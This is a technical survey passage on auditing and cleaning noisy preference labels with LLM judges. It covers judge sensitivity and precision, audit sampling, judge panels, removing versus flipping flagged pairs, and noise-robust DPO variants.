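The newer models are much better on JudgeBench, whose labels come from external verification rather than crowdworkers, as *RTLC* (2026) notes. They have hardly improved on MT-Bench, where the labels record experts' preferences. Some of the remaining disagreement there is probably a matter of taste, which a more capable judge can't remove. MT-Bench is the closer guide to how a judge will perform on most preference datasets.

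Cheaper judges can be far less accurate. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) tested Qwen3-32B with replies capped at 64 tokens, which left it little room to reason. It scored 86.8% on RewardBench but only 61.5% on JudgeBench. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, the judge must pick the best of four responses, so guessing scores 25%. *RewardBench 2* reports that models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Qwen3-32B scored 73.2%, and 82.7% when it only had to compare the best response with one other. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a much smaller reward model, scored 87.6% and 95.0% on the same two tasks. Those two scores are slightly inflated because Nandakishore chose the model for its place on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, but it also beat Qwen3-32B on RewardBench and JudgeBench.

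Gemini 3.1 Pro's RewardBench score implies a sensitivity of 95.6% and a false-flag rate of 4.4%. If 10% of a dataset's labels are wrong, 71% of the model's flags would be right at those rates, but only 38% at the rates implied by its MT-Bench score. If 25% are wrong, the figures rise to 88% and 65%. All of these estimates may be too high, because annotators probably make more mistakes on pairs that are also hard for a judge.

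A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded answers to legal questions and agreed with experts almost equally well, scoring 0.715 and 0.726 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But GPT-5.4 wrongly failed about 1.3 answers for each one it wrongly passed, while Gemini wrongly failed more than three. Anyone cleaning a dataset therefore needs to measure $s$ and $f$ separately on that dataset.

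### Checking the pairs that the judge did not flag

Having annotators check only the flagged pairs measures the judge's precision but not how many wrong labels it missed.

Measuring the judge's sensitivity requires checking unflagged pairs, because the flags alone don't show how many errors it missed. In the first example, the judge flags 350 of every 1,000 pairs, and 200 of those flags are right. If 50 of the 650 unflagged labels are wrong, sensitivity is 80%. If 200 of them are wrong, the flags would look the same, but the true error rate would be 40%, the judge would have caught only half of the errors, and nearly a third of the unflagged labels would be wrong.

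A simple random sample of the whole dataset covers both groups. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for a judge with 80% sensitivity and a 20% false-flag rate.

| Pairs relabelled | Wrong labels in dataset | Error rate | Sensitivity | False-flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | ±8 | ±16 | ±9 | ±16 |
| 400 | 25% | ±4 | ±8 | ±5 | ±8 |
| 1,000 | 25% | ±3 | ±5 | ±3 | ±5 |
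| 100 | 10% | ±6 | ±25 | ±8 | ±18 |
| 400 | 10% | ±3 | ±12 | ±4 | ±9 |
| 1,000 | 10% | ±2 | ±8 | ±3 | ±6 |

A hundred pairs are enough to identify a very poor judge but not to choose between two decent ones. Four hundred pairs give usable estimates for most purposes. Sensitivity is the hardest to estimate precisely because it depends only on the wrong labels, and a sample of 400 from the cleaner dataset contains only about 40 of them.

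The alternative is to draw separate random samples of flagged and unflagged pairs, which guarantees enough of each. The data cleaner then has to weight the results by the size of each group. If $p$ is the precision and $m$ is the share of unflagged labels that are wrong, then

$$s = \frac{qp}{qp + (1-q)m}$$

In the cleaner dataset, $m$ is only 2.7%, so 200 unflagged pairs would include about five wrong labels. Finding two more or two fewer would change the estimated sensitivity a lot. This is a reason to check more unflagged pairs than flagged ones when measuring sensitivity, and more flagged pairs than unflagged ones when measuring precision.

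### From the flag rate to the error rate

The flag rate is not an estimate of the error rate. A judge with a false-flag rate of 20% flags a fifth of a dataset that has no errors at all. Solving the flag-rate formula for $e$ gives a correction:

$$e = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

With 35% of pairs flagged, this is $(0.35-0.20)/(0.80-0.20)$, or 25%. With 26% flagged, it is 10%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents it for language-model judges.

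The correction is sensitive to small errors when its denominator, $s-f$, is small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of $s-f$. For a poor judge with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-flag rate of 40%, an error of one point in the flag rate moves the estimate by five points, compared with less than two for the judge in the example.

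Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the correction is worth using. Someone who has relabelled a random sample could, after all, just count the wrong labels in it. When the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of label, so that $s = 1-f$, and the sample is large, the correction has the lower variance only if $e$ lies within

$$\frac{1}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4(s-f)^2}}$$

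For a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-flag rate of 10%, the correction is more precise than counting when the true error rate is between 17% and 83%. For a judge with rates of 80% and 20%, the number under the root is negative, so counting is always better. With 400 relabelled pairs and a true error rate of 25%, counting gives a margin of about 4 points, while the correction with this second judge gives about 6.5. Lee and colleagues estimated the rates of seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous chatbots. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat counting, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close.

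The correction is more useful when the relabelled sample comes from a different batch than the one being measured. For example, a developer might audit one batch of pairs and then receive another from the same annotators, with the same kind of prompts. If the judge flags 26% of the new batch, the correction estimates that 10% of the new labels are wrong, without anyone relabelling them. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate stays unbiased when the error rate changes between batches, provided that $s$ and $f$ stay the same. That assumption would be hard to defend between the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF, for example.

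### A test on labels with checkable answers

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon et al., 2024) reports the most thorough test of this kind of flagging. The test used labels for whether a text is factually consistent with a source, rather than preference labels. Factual consistency is easier to determine than which of two responses is better.

They took 160 examples from each of four datasets and had GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B label them, each with four different prompts. For each example, they averaged the probabilities the models gave to "consistent" and "inconsistent", took the more likely label as the verdict and used its average probability as the confidence. Where the verdict contradicted the original label, two of the researchers relabelled the example without seeing the verdict or the original label. They agreed on 75.7% of these examples at first and on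 93.2% after discussion. The last column of the table shows the share of contradicted labels that they found to be wrong.

| Dataset | Task | Verdict contradicts label | Label wrong | Contradictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

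The models found many wrong labels, but on three of the four datasets, most of the labels they disagreed with were correct. Precision was lowest on the dataset with the fewest wrong labels, as expected from the arithmetic above.

The more confident the models were in contradicting a label, the more often the experts agreed with them. Above 95% confidence, more than two thirds of the contradicted labels were wrong. Nahum and colleagues saw the same trend in SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries rated from 1 to 5. There they used a simple margin rule, considering only ratings that differed from the models' by more than one point.

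The study could not measure the models' sensitivity because the experts did not check labels that the models accepted. Any error that the models shared with the original annotators counts as a correct label, so the true error rates are probably somewhat higher than those in the table.

The team also tested the effect on training by fine-tuning DeBERTa-v3, a small text classifier, and a version of it already trained on a similar task. Before training, they either removed or flipped the labels that the models contradicted with high confidence, with removal discarding the whole example. With a strict enough threshold, both treatments improved on the untouched data, by up to 4%, and flipping did better than removal. When they treated the same number of randomly chosen examples instead, the benefit disappeared, and removal did less damage than flipping. Nahum and colleagues suggest that flipping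 did better because it kept more data and because these datasets had many errors to fix. However, they corrected the test labels only where the models' labels had differed, which may slightly favour classifiers trained on the models' corrections.

### Raising the threshold

A data cleaner who wants fewer false flags can require the rejected response to lead by more than zero. Writing precision as odds, the ratio of right flags to wrong ones, shows what this has to achieve:

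$$\frac{\text{right flags}}{\text{wrong flags}} = \frac{e}{1-e} \times \frac{s}{f}$$

The first factor depends on the dataset, not the judge. A stricter threshold lowers both $s$ and $f$, so it increases the share of flags that are right only if $f$ falls by a larger proportion than $s$. With 10% wrong labels, half of the flags are right when $s$ is nine times $f$. For 80% to be right, $s$ must be 36 times $f$.

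The next table uses invented rates to show the trade-off on a dataset with 10% wrong labels. The lead is how far the rejected response scores above the chosen one, averaged over both orders, on the 10-point scale from the previous section.

| Flag if the lead is | Sensitivity | False-flag rate | Pairs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 80% | 20% | 26% | 31% |
| At least 2 | 60% | 5% | 10.5% | 57% |
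| At least 4 | 30% | 1% | 3.9% | 77% |

About three in four of the strictest rule's flags are correct, but it misses 70% of the wrong labels. A low threshold may be fine if people review the flagged pairs, but flipping labels automatically requires a high one.

A judge's own probabilities can replace the lead, but they can be far from its actual accuracy. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) compared them with human preferences on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot responses. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on 72.4% of pairs, and its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 22 percentage points on average. Asking the model to state its confidence in words or numbers worked no better. Its stated confidence was higher for a right verdict than for a wrong one only 55% of the time, barely above chance.

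Imitating disagreement between people worked better. Jung and colleagues prompted the judge five times, each time with five examples labelled by a different annotator, and averaged the resulting probabilities. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank to 9.5 points, and a right verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one 72% of the time. The method needs some human-labelled examples and five calls per pair.

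Rescaling a judge's confidence is an easier way to correct overconfidence, but it cannot improve how the verdicts are ranked by confidence. Nandakishore tried it on a judge called CLM, whose accuracy was close to chance. Rescaling with a single number fitted on separate data cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from as much as 40 points to at most 6. But on five of six benchmarks, no threshold kept the error rate of the accepted verdicts below 10%, because even the most confident verdicts were often wrong.

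### A threshold with a guarantee

When a threshold is picked because it looks best on the relabelled sample, its measured precision tends to be too high, because some thresholds look good by luck. The simplest protection is to choose the threshold on one part of the sample and measure its precision on the rest. Jung and colleagues give a stricter method that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people.

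The procedure starts with the highest confidence threshold and counts how often the judge disagrees with human labels on pairs where its confidence is above that threshold. It then uses the exact binomial distribution to calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. As long as this limit is below the target, the procedure lowers the threshold a little and tests again, and it keeps the last threshold that passes. With 500 human-labelled pairs and an allowed failure rate of 10%, the chosen threshold should meet the target in at least 90% of repetitions.

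On pairs of summaries, the method met its target of 90% agreement in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits and gave a verdict on 55.7% of pairs. Using GPT-4 Turbo with a threshold chosen only because it looked good enough on the 500 pairs met the target in 47.5% of splits. Trusting the model's stated probabilities and setting the threshold at 90% met it in 42.0%. On conversations with chatbots, where the target was 85%, trusting the stated probabilities succeeded only 0.1% of the time.

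The method also tended to avoid matters of taste. On average, 90% of human annotators sided with the majority on pairs where the judge was confident enough to give a verdict, compared with 82% on pairs where it abstained.

Jung and colleagues guarantee agreement over all confident verdicts, most of which will support the existing label. Data cleaners need that guarantee for the verdicts that contradict the label, since those are the flags. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of its confident verdicts and 10% of labels are wrong. Out of 1,000 confident verdicts, it correctly contradicts 90 wrong labels and mistakenly contradicts 90 correct ones, so only half of its flags are right.

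The test should therefore use only flagged pairs. We can be 90% sure that at least 80% of flags are right if a random sample of 100 flags contains at most 14 mistakes. With 50 flags, the limit is 5. Even if none are mistakes, the sample needs at least 11 flags. A very strict threshold can leave too few flags in a general audit sample, so it makes sense to draw extra flagged pairs for the test.

### Panels of judges

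Requiring several judges to agree also makes flags stricter. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, had GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 compare corrections of ungrammatical sentences, and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed. Four people then judged 50 unanimous pairs and 50 on which the models had split. Where at least three of the four people agreed, the models' verdict matched theirs on 77.4% of the unanimous pairs and 57.9% of the split ones.

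Those percentages are 24 out of 31 and 11 out of 19, so the difference could easily be chance. People reached a consensus significantly more often on pairs where the judges were unanimous, which suggests that unanimity filters out ambiguous cases. On an existing benchmark with human labels, Ryu and colleagues found that the three judges were individually right 75.5% to 80.5% of the time. Their majority vote was right 79.0% of the time, slightly less often than the best single judge, and their unanimous verdicts were right 83.1% of the time.

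Unanimity would be much more powerful if judges made their mistakes independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far they are from doing so. The nine judges came from seven model families, and their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For every pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. If the average correlation is $\bar\phi$, a panel of $k$ judges is worth

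$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or 2.2 votes. However many judges of this kind join the panel, it can never be worth more than $1/0.391$, about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

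The result was similar on 1,000 RewardBench pairs, where the panel gave only as much information as two independent votes. Its majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time. Having the judges reason before answering made their errors on the sentence task more alike. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, and the most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy recovered very little of the lost information.

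Flagging a pair only when two judges both object raises precision, but less so if their errors are correlated. Suppose 10% of a dataset's labels are wrong, and each judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-flag rate of 20%, which gives a single judge a precision of 31%. If the judges' errors are independent, both flag 64% of wrong labels and 4% of correct ones, and precision rises to 64%. If their errors correlate at 0.4 among both wrong and correct labels, both flag about 70% of wrong labels and 10% of correct ones, and precision rises only to 43%.

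High agreement between judges is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four judges grade answers to legal questions and turned the grades into preference pairs. Replacing the main judge's grades with another's preserved the direction of 91.7% of pairs and reversed only 1.2%. The dataset doesn't depend much on the choice of judge, but all four judges could still make the same mistakes.

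Panels do better when human labels determine how the judges' verdicts are combined. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, trained a mixture of judges on human ratings of dialogue, and its scores correlated with people's about 30% better than those of single judges. The single judges were unreliable on that task, so there was more room for improvement than on RewardBench. A data cleaner who has already relabelled an audit sample can test the best single judge against a panel on that sample before paying for several verdicts on every pair. If the panel does better, it need not be large, since the first five of Kohli's nine judges supplied 90% of the full panel's independent information.

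## Removing, flipping or keeping a flagged pair

Removing a flagged pair shrinks the dataset, flipping its label can make a correct label wrong, and keeping it unchanged leaves any error in place. The best choice depends mostly on the fraction of flagged labels that are actually wrong.

### What removal and flipping leave behind

In the previous section's first example, a judge with a sensitivity $s$ of 80% and a false-flag rate $f$ of 20% flagged 200 of 250 wrong labels and 150 of 750 correct ones. Removing all 350 pairs leaves 650, including the 50 wrong labels that the judge missed, so the residual noise is 7.7%. In general, with a true error rate of $e$ and a flag rate of $q$, removal keeps a share $1-q$ of the data and leaves

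$$\text{noise after removal} = \frac{e(1-s)}{1-q}$$

Flipping keeps all 1,000 pairs. It corrects 200 labels but spoils 150 that were correct. With the 50 that the judge missed, that makes 200 wrong labels, or 20%:

$$\text{noise after flipping} = e(1-s) + (1-e)f$$

Flipping reduces the noise only if it corrects more labels than it spoils, so more than half of the flags must be right. The table applies both formulas to judges that are equally accurate on wrong and correct labels, so $f = 1-s$.

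| Wrong labels | Judge accuracy | Precision | Data left after removal | Noise after removal | Noise after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 57% | 65% | 7.7% | 20% |
| 25% | 90% | 75% | 70% | 3.6% | 10% |
| 10% | 80% | 31% | 74% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 82% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 5% | 80% | 17% | 77% | 1.3% | 20% |

If 10% of the labels are wrong and the judge is 80% accurate, flipping every flagged pair doubles the share of wrong labels to 20%, while removing those pairs cuts it to 2.7%. If only 5% of the labels are wrong, flipping quadruples the share, again to 20%.

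The last column depends only on the judge's accuracy, because flipping every disagreement amounts to having the judge relabel the whole dataset. The labels it agrees with already match its verdicts, and flipping makes the others match. The original labels matter only for pairs that the judge scores as ties. Yeh and Li tested this kind of flipping, and on all four of their datasets it produced models with a lower average reward than removal did.

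A threshold above zero prevents this wholesale replacement. Where the judge prefers the rejected response by less than the threshold, the original label stands.

### Weighing lost data against noise

Removal always leaves less noise than flipping in the table, but it also leaves less data. Comparing the two requires an estimate of how much a noisy pair is worth. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied how many preference pairs a model needs when a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels has flipped at random. To guarantee the same quality as DPO on clean data, their noise-corrected version of DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs. Turning this around gives an effective size, the equivalent amount of clean data as a share of the original dataset:

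$$\text{effective size} = \text{share kept} \times (1 - 2 \times \text{noise})^2$$

A dataset with 25% wrong labels has an effective size of 0.25 times its actual size, so 1,000 of its pairs are as useful as about 250 clean ones. With 50% wrong labels, the labels are random and the effective size is zero.

| Wrong labels | Judge accuracy | Untouched | After removal | After flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
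| 25% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 80% | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

Flipping every disagreement beats removal once the judge is about 88% accurate if 25% of the labels are wrong, or about 96% accurate if 10% are wrong. The best judges in Norman and colleagues' tests agreed with MT-Bench's expert labels 85% of the time, so removal is usually the safer choice if every flag gets the same treatment. In the last row, even removal does more harm than good, because it discards 19 correct labels for every 4 wrong ones.

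These figures are a rough guide. Chowdhury and colleagues proved their result for a simplified class of models, with random errors and a known error rate. The result applies to their corrected loss, not to plain DPO, which treats every label as correct. Noise probably degrades plain DPO more than the formula predicts, so flipping's narrow advantage in the second row, 0.64 against 0.60, could easily reverse in practice.

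### A rule based on precision

Different flagged pairs can get different treatments. Suppose the rest of the dataset has $N$ pairs and a noise of $m$, and a data cleaner is deciding whether to include another $n$ pairs with a noise of $\eta$. Counted in clean pairs, the combined dataset is worth

$$\frac{\big[N(1-2m) + n(1-2\eta)\big]^2}{N+n}$$

If $n$ is small, including the extra pairs raises this value when $1-2\eta$ is more than half of $1-2m$. If the rest of the data is nearly clean, this requires $\eta$ to be below about 25%. Noisier pairs still carry some information, but training gives them the same weight as good ones, so they dilute the data.

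If a data cleaner keeps the original labels in a group of flagged pairs, the fraction of wrong labels equals the precision of the flags, because each correct flag marks a wrong label. If the cleaner flips the labels, the fraction is one minus the precision. The cleaner should therefore keep the labels if fewer than about 25% of the flags are correct, flip them if more than about 75% are correct, and remove the pairs if the precision is in between. Flipping reduces the noise when precision is above 50%, but it is better than removal only above about 75%.

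This example applies the rule to 1,000 pairs, 100 of which have wrong labels. It uses the hypothetical judge from the previous section, whose precision rose from 31% to 77% as the required lead grew.

| Lead | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged | Precision | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 but below 2 | 20 | 135 | 13% | Keep |
| 2 or more but below 4 | 30 | 36 | 45% | Remove |
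| 4 or more | 30 | 9 | 77% | Flip |

This leaves 934 pairs, 49 of them with wrong labels, and an effective size of 0.75. Removing every flagged pair gives 0.66, barely more than the 0.64 for the untouched data. Removing only the pairs with a lead of 2 or more gives 0.74. Most of the gain therefore comes from keeping the weakly flagged pairs, and flipping the most strongly flagged ones instead of removing them adds very little.

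The precision in such a table has to come from auditing each band separately. The 31% precision across all flags would suggest removing every flagged pair, even though most of the weak flags are mistakes.

### When the judge and the annotators fail on the same pairs

The first two tables assume that the judge is as accurate on pairs that the annotators got wrong as on the rest. This is unlikely, because some pairs are harder for both the annotators and the judge. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of an easy pair and a hard one. Annotators will rarely disagree when a user asks to move a meeting to 10 AM and one response moves it to 2 PM, but they often will when one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy.

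In the next example, annotators mislabel 10% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones, while the judge mislabels 10% and 30%. Overall, 25% of labels are wrong and the judge is 80% accurate, as before.

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Wrong labels | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Wrong labels flagged | 45 | 140 | 185 |
| Correct labels flagged | 45 | 90 | 135 |
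| Pairs left after removal | 410 | 270 | 680 |
| Wrong labels left after removal | 5 | 60 | 65 |

Removal now leaves 9.6% noise instead of 7.7%, and nearly all of it is in the hard pairs, where 22% of the remaining labels are wrong. Hard pairs also shrink from half of the dataset to 40%, so the model trains on fewer of the comparisons it probably has most to learn from. Flipping still leaves 20% noise, because it replaces the labels with the judge's verdicts and the judge is wrong as often as before.

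In the most extreme case, the judge is wrong only on pairs that the annotators also got wrong. With the same overall rates, it would flag only 50 of the 250 wrong labels and no correct ones. Removing the flagged pairs would leave 21% of the remaining labels wrong, and flipping their labels would leave 20% wrong, so neither would help much.

An audit can detect this if it records each pair's difficulty, or at least its type of prompt, and measures sensitivity and false flags for each group. *CleanRM* uses a few clean labels to train a model that estimates error rates for each example rather than for each group. The method works with ratings of single responses, so a data cleaner would have to adapt it for preference pairs.

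### Confident reversals, bad pairs and close calls

Results on real datasets support flipping a label when the evidence against it is strong. Nahum and colleagues found this with text classifiers, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million to train a family of reward models. For an experimental version of their 8-billion-parameter model, they searched the 14 million discarded pairs for those whose reversed order agreed with human preferences, flipped them, and added them to the training data. The model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

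Extra data alone probably doesn't explain this. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding flipped pairs helped at every stage. But Liu and colleagues had much better evidence than one judge's disagreement. They checked labels against a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs, and against either a group of language-model judges or their best reward model. The judges received similar human-labelled examples. In a separate test, filtering with judges without these examples improved the reward model by only 0.1 points.

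A pair with two bad responses should be removed, however confident the judge is about which is better. If both responses help with a burglary, DPO will make one of them more likely whichever is labeled as preferred. The judge agrees with the label on about half of such pairs, so checking only flagged pairs would miss many of them. Asking the judge whether the responses in every pair are acceptable would catch more.

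Close calls are different again, because a label that goes against the judge may not be a mistake at all. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out how well anyone could tell a flipped label from a genuine one using a single annotation. They assumed that the two were equally likely beforehand and that the true difference in reward, $d$, was known exactly. Even then, the lowest possible error rate is

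$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

This is about 2% for a lead of 4 in reward, 12% for a lead of 2, and 38% for a lead of 0.5, which is not much better than guessing. The limit exists because the Bradley-Terry model expects some labels to favor the lower-reward response even when annotators make no mistakes. A better judge can't lower it, because the formula already assumes perfect knowledge of the rewards. More annotations of the same pair would help. Without them, the sensible options are to keep the label or soften it.

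### Source-Aware Cleaning

Yeh and colleagues turned their six sources of unreliability into a cleaning method that uses all three treatments, called Source-Aware Cleaning. It relies on their committee of eight reward models rather than on a judge. They applied it to HH-RLHF as follows:

- If no reward model supports the label, they flip the pair, because plain mislabelling was the most common problem in this group.
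- If one to three support the label and the pair is from the harmlessness half, they remove it, because both responses are often bad.
- They keep everything else, including helpfulness pairs with low support, on the grounds that these mostly reflect differences in taste.

This flips about 7% of the dataset and removes about 8%, going by their published percentages. Removing every pair with low or no support would have discarded more than a quarter of the dataset.

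They then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B once on the cleaned data and once on the original. GPT-4o compared the two models' responses to 100 prompts, and the model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time. This was the highest figure of any method they tried, including removing every pair where GPT-4o disagreed with the label, or flipping every such pair. The figure was 71–73% with three other training algorithms in place of DPO.

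The result is encouraging but imprecise. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, and counting ties as successes inflates the method's score. Yeh and colleagues also report that the model's accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but they tested each model on its own version of the test set. Cleaning had changed the second version, so some of the improvement may come from easier questions.

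The groups also only approximate the sources. Some harmlessness pairs with low support do have a better response, and some pairs with no support have two bad responses.

### Softening labels instead of editing them

A developer can also leave the dataset alone and change the training loss. The simplest way is to replace the all-or-nothing label with a soft label $t$, the probability that the chosen response really is better. If $\Delta$ is the chosen response's lead in implicit reward, the loss for the pair becomes

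$$-\,t \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-t)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

Training then pushes the lead up with a strength of $t - \sigma(\Delta)$. With $t = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, and with $t = 0$ it is DPO on the flipped pair. With $t = 0.5$ training pushes the lead toward zero, which suits a pair the data cleaner believes is a tie. For a band of flagged pairs, one minus the precision is a natural value for $t$. The middle band in the example above, where 45% of the flags were right, would get a soft label of 0.55 and have very little influence on the model.

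Label smoothing applies the same softening to every pair, setting $t = 1 - \varepsilon$ for an assumed error rate $\varepsilon$. The resulting method is called conservative DPO, or cDPO. Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss, rDPO, goes the other way. It subtracts some of the loss for the reversed label and rescales the result:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label}) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(\text{reversed label})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

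Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary DPO loss. The subtraction makes the loss equal, on average over random flips, to the DPO loss on clean labels.

Xu and colleagues propose a third loss, for which they estimate the probability that each pair's label is flipped. The loss gives a pair no weight when that probability is 50%. Above 50%, it trains the model to prefer the response that was labeled as worse.

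The table shows how these losses treat a pair where the better response already leads by 2. The assumed flip probability is 10%, and the last column averages over 90% correct and 10% reversed labels. A positive number in that column means training still favours the better response.

| Loss | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a reversed label | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | +0.02 |
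| cDPO | 0.02 | 0.78 | −0.06 |
| rDPO | 0.24 | 1.01 | +0.12 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.43 | +0.05 |

rDPO's push is +0.12, exactly what DPO's would be with clean labels. cDPO pushes the model away from the better response because it softens data that the wrong labels have already softened. Xu and colleagues' loss halves the weight of the reversed label and barely changes the weight of the correct one.

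Experiments show the same weakness in cDPO. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, its average reward was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.99 with rDPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. On Anthropic's dialogue data, cDPO again did worse than plain DPO, and rDPO did better. These results are evidence against softening every label equally, but not against softening only the suspect ones.

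### Letting the model correct labels as it trains

Newer losses use the model's own disagreement with a label as evidence that the label is wrong. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each pair as possibly correct, flipped or tied. At each step, it compares the chosen response's lead over the rejected one with the average lead in recent training. An unusually high lead suggests a correct label, an unusually low one suggests a flip, and one near the average suggests a tie. The method turns this comparison into three weights, which mix the ordinary DPO loss, the loss for the flipped pair and a loss that pulls the lead towards zero. Training starts with plain DPO and adds the corrections later, because an untrained model's leads mean little.

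Across 57 combinations of training dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO's responses won an average of 60.5% of comparisons against DPO's, followed by rDPO's with 55.5%. In its worst case, PLC-DPO won 41.2%. The flipped-pair loss seems to matter, since removing it in one set of tests lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%. PLC-DPO also handled ties well, winning 68.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same data when Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the pairs with pairs of equally scored responses.

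Luo and colleagues tested PLC-DPO against their own method, RW-DPO. When the model strongly contradicts a pair's label, RW-DPO reduces the pair's weight or, in extreme cases, reverses the label. All other pairs keep their full weight. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs after flipping some of the labels at random. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the unflipped labels, as judged by a reward model.

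| Method | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | Not tested | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | Not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Both newer methods did as well with 30% of labels flipped as with none, without the advantage cDPO and rDPO had of being given the true flip rate. But PLC-DPO does not seem to have succeeded by finding the flipped labels. Luo and colleagues calculated that flipped pairs received the same share of its corrections as they made up of the data, as if it had corrected pairs at random. One possible reason is that it compares each lead with the average, so it can treat a label as suspect even when the model mildly agrees with it. Cho and colleagues report better results from their own test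 with 20% of labels flipped, in which the method gave a flipped pair a higher flip weight than an untouched pair 73% of the time.

RW-DPO targeted its corrections better, but it still caught only 30–31% of the flipped labels while flagging 11–13% of the others. A strong outside judge should do considerably better than a 1.5-billion-parameter model that is still learning from the same labels. The model may also confirm its own early mistakes, a risk that Cho and colleagues acknowledge and try to limit with the delayed start. They warn against reading the method's weights as an audit of the labels, so a developer who needs a list of errors or a cleaned dataset to share still has to check the labels separately.

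## How models trained on judge-cleaned data perform

The formulas in the previous section predict how many wrong labels remain after cleaning, but not whether cleaning improves the trained model. The direct test is to train one model on the original dataset and another on the cleaned one, then compare their responses. Yeh and Li did this for 13 cleaning methods in their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, and found mixed results for GPT-4o as a judge.

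### What PrefCleanBench compares

Two of the methods use GPT-4o with the prompt described earlier. One removes the flagged pairs, and the other flips them.

Six methods use reward models. Four of them use a committee of six publicly available models and treat a label as wrong if all six, or more than half, score the rejected response higher. The other two average the scores of eight reward models trained on the dataset itself and target the pairs whose chosen response scores lowest relative to the rejected one. Each of these three rules has one version that removes the pairs it identifies and another that flips their labels.

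The last five methods are rules of thumb. Two keep only 6,000 prompts, selected for the number or variety of their topic tags. The other three measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response.

Yeh and Li applied each method to HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B to imitate the chosen responses in each cleaned dataset, then trained it with DPO on the same data. Cleaning therefore affects both stages of training. If a method flips a label, the model first learns to imitate the originally rejected response, then learns to prefer it.

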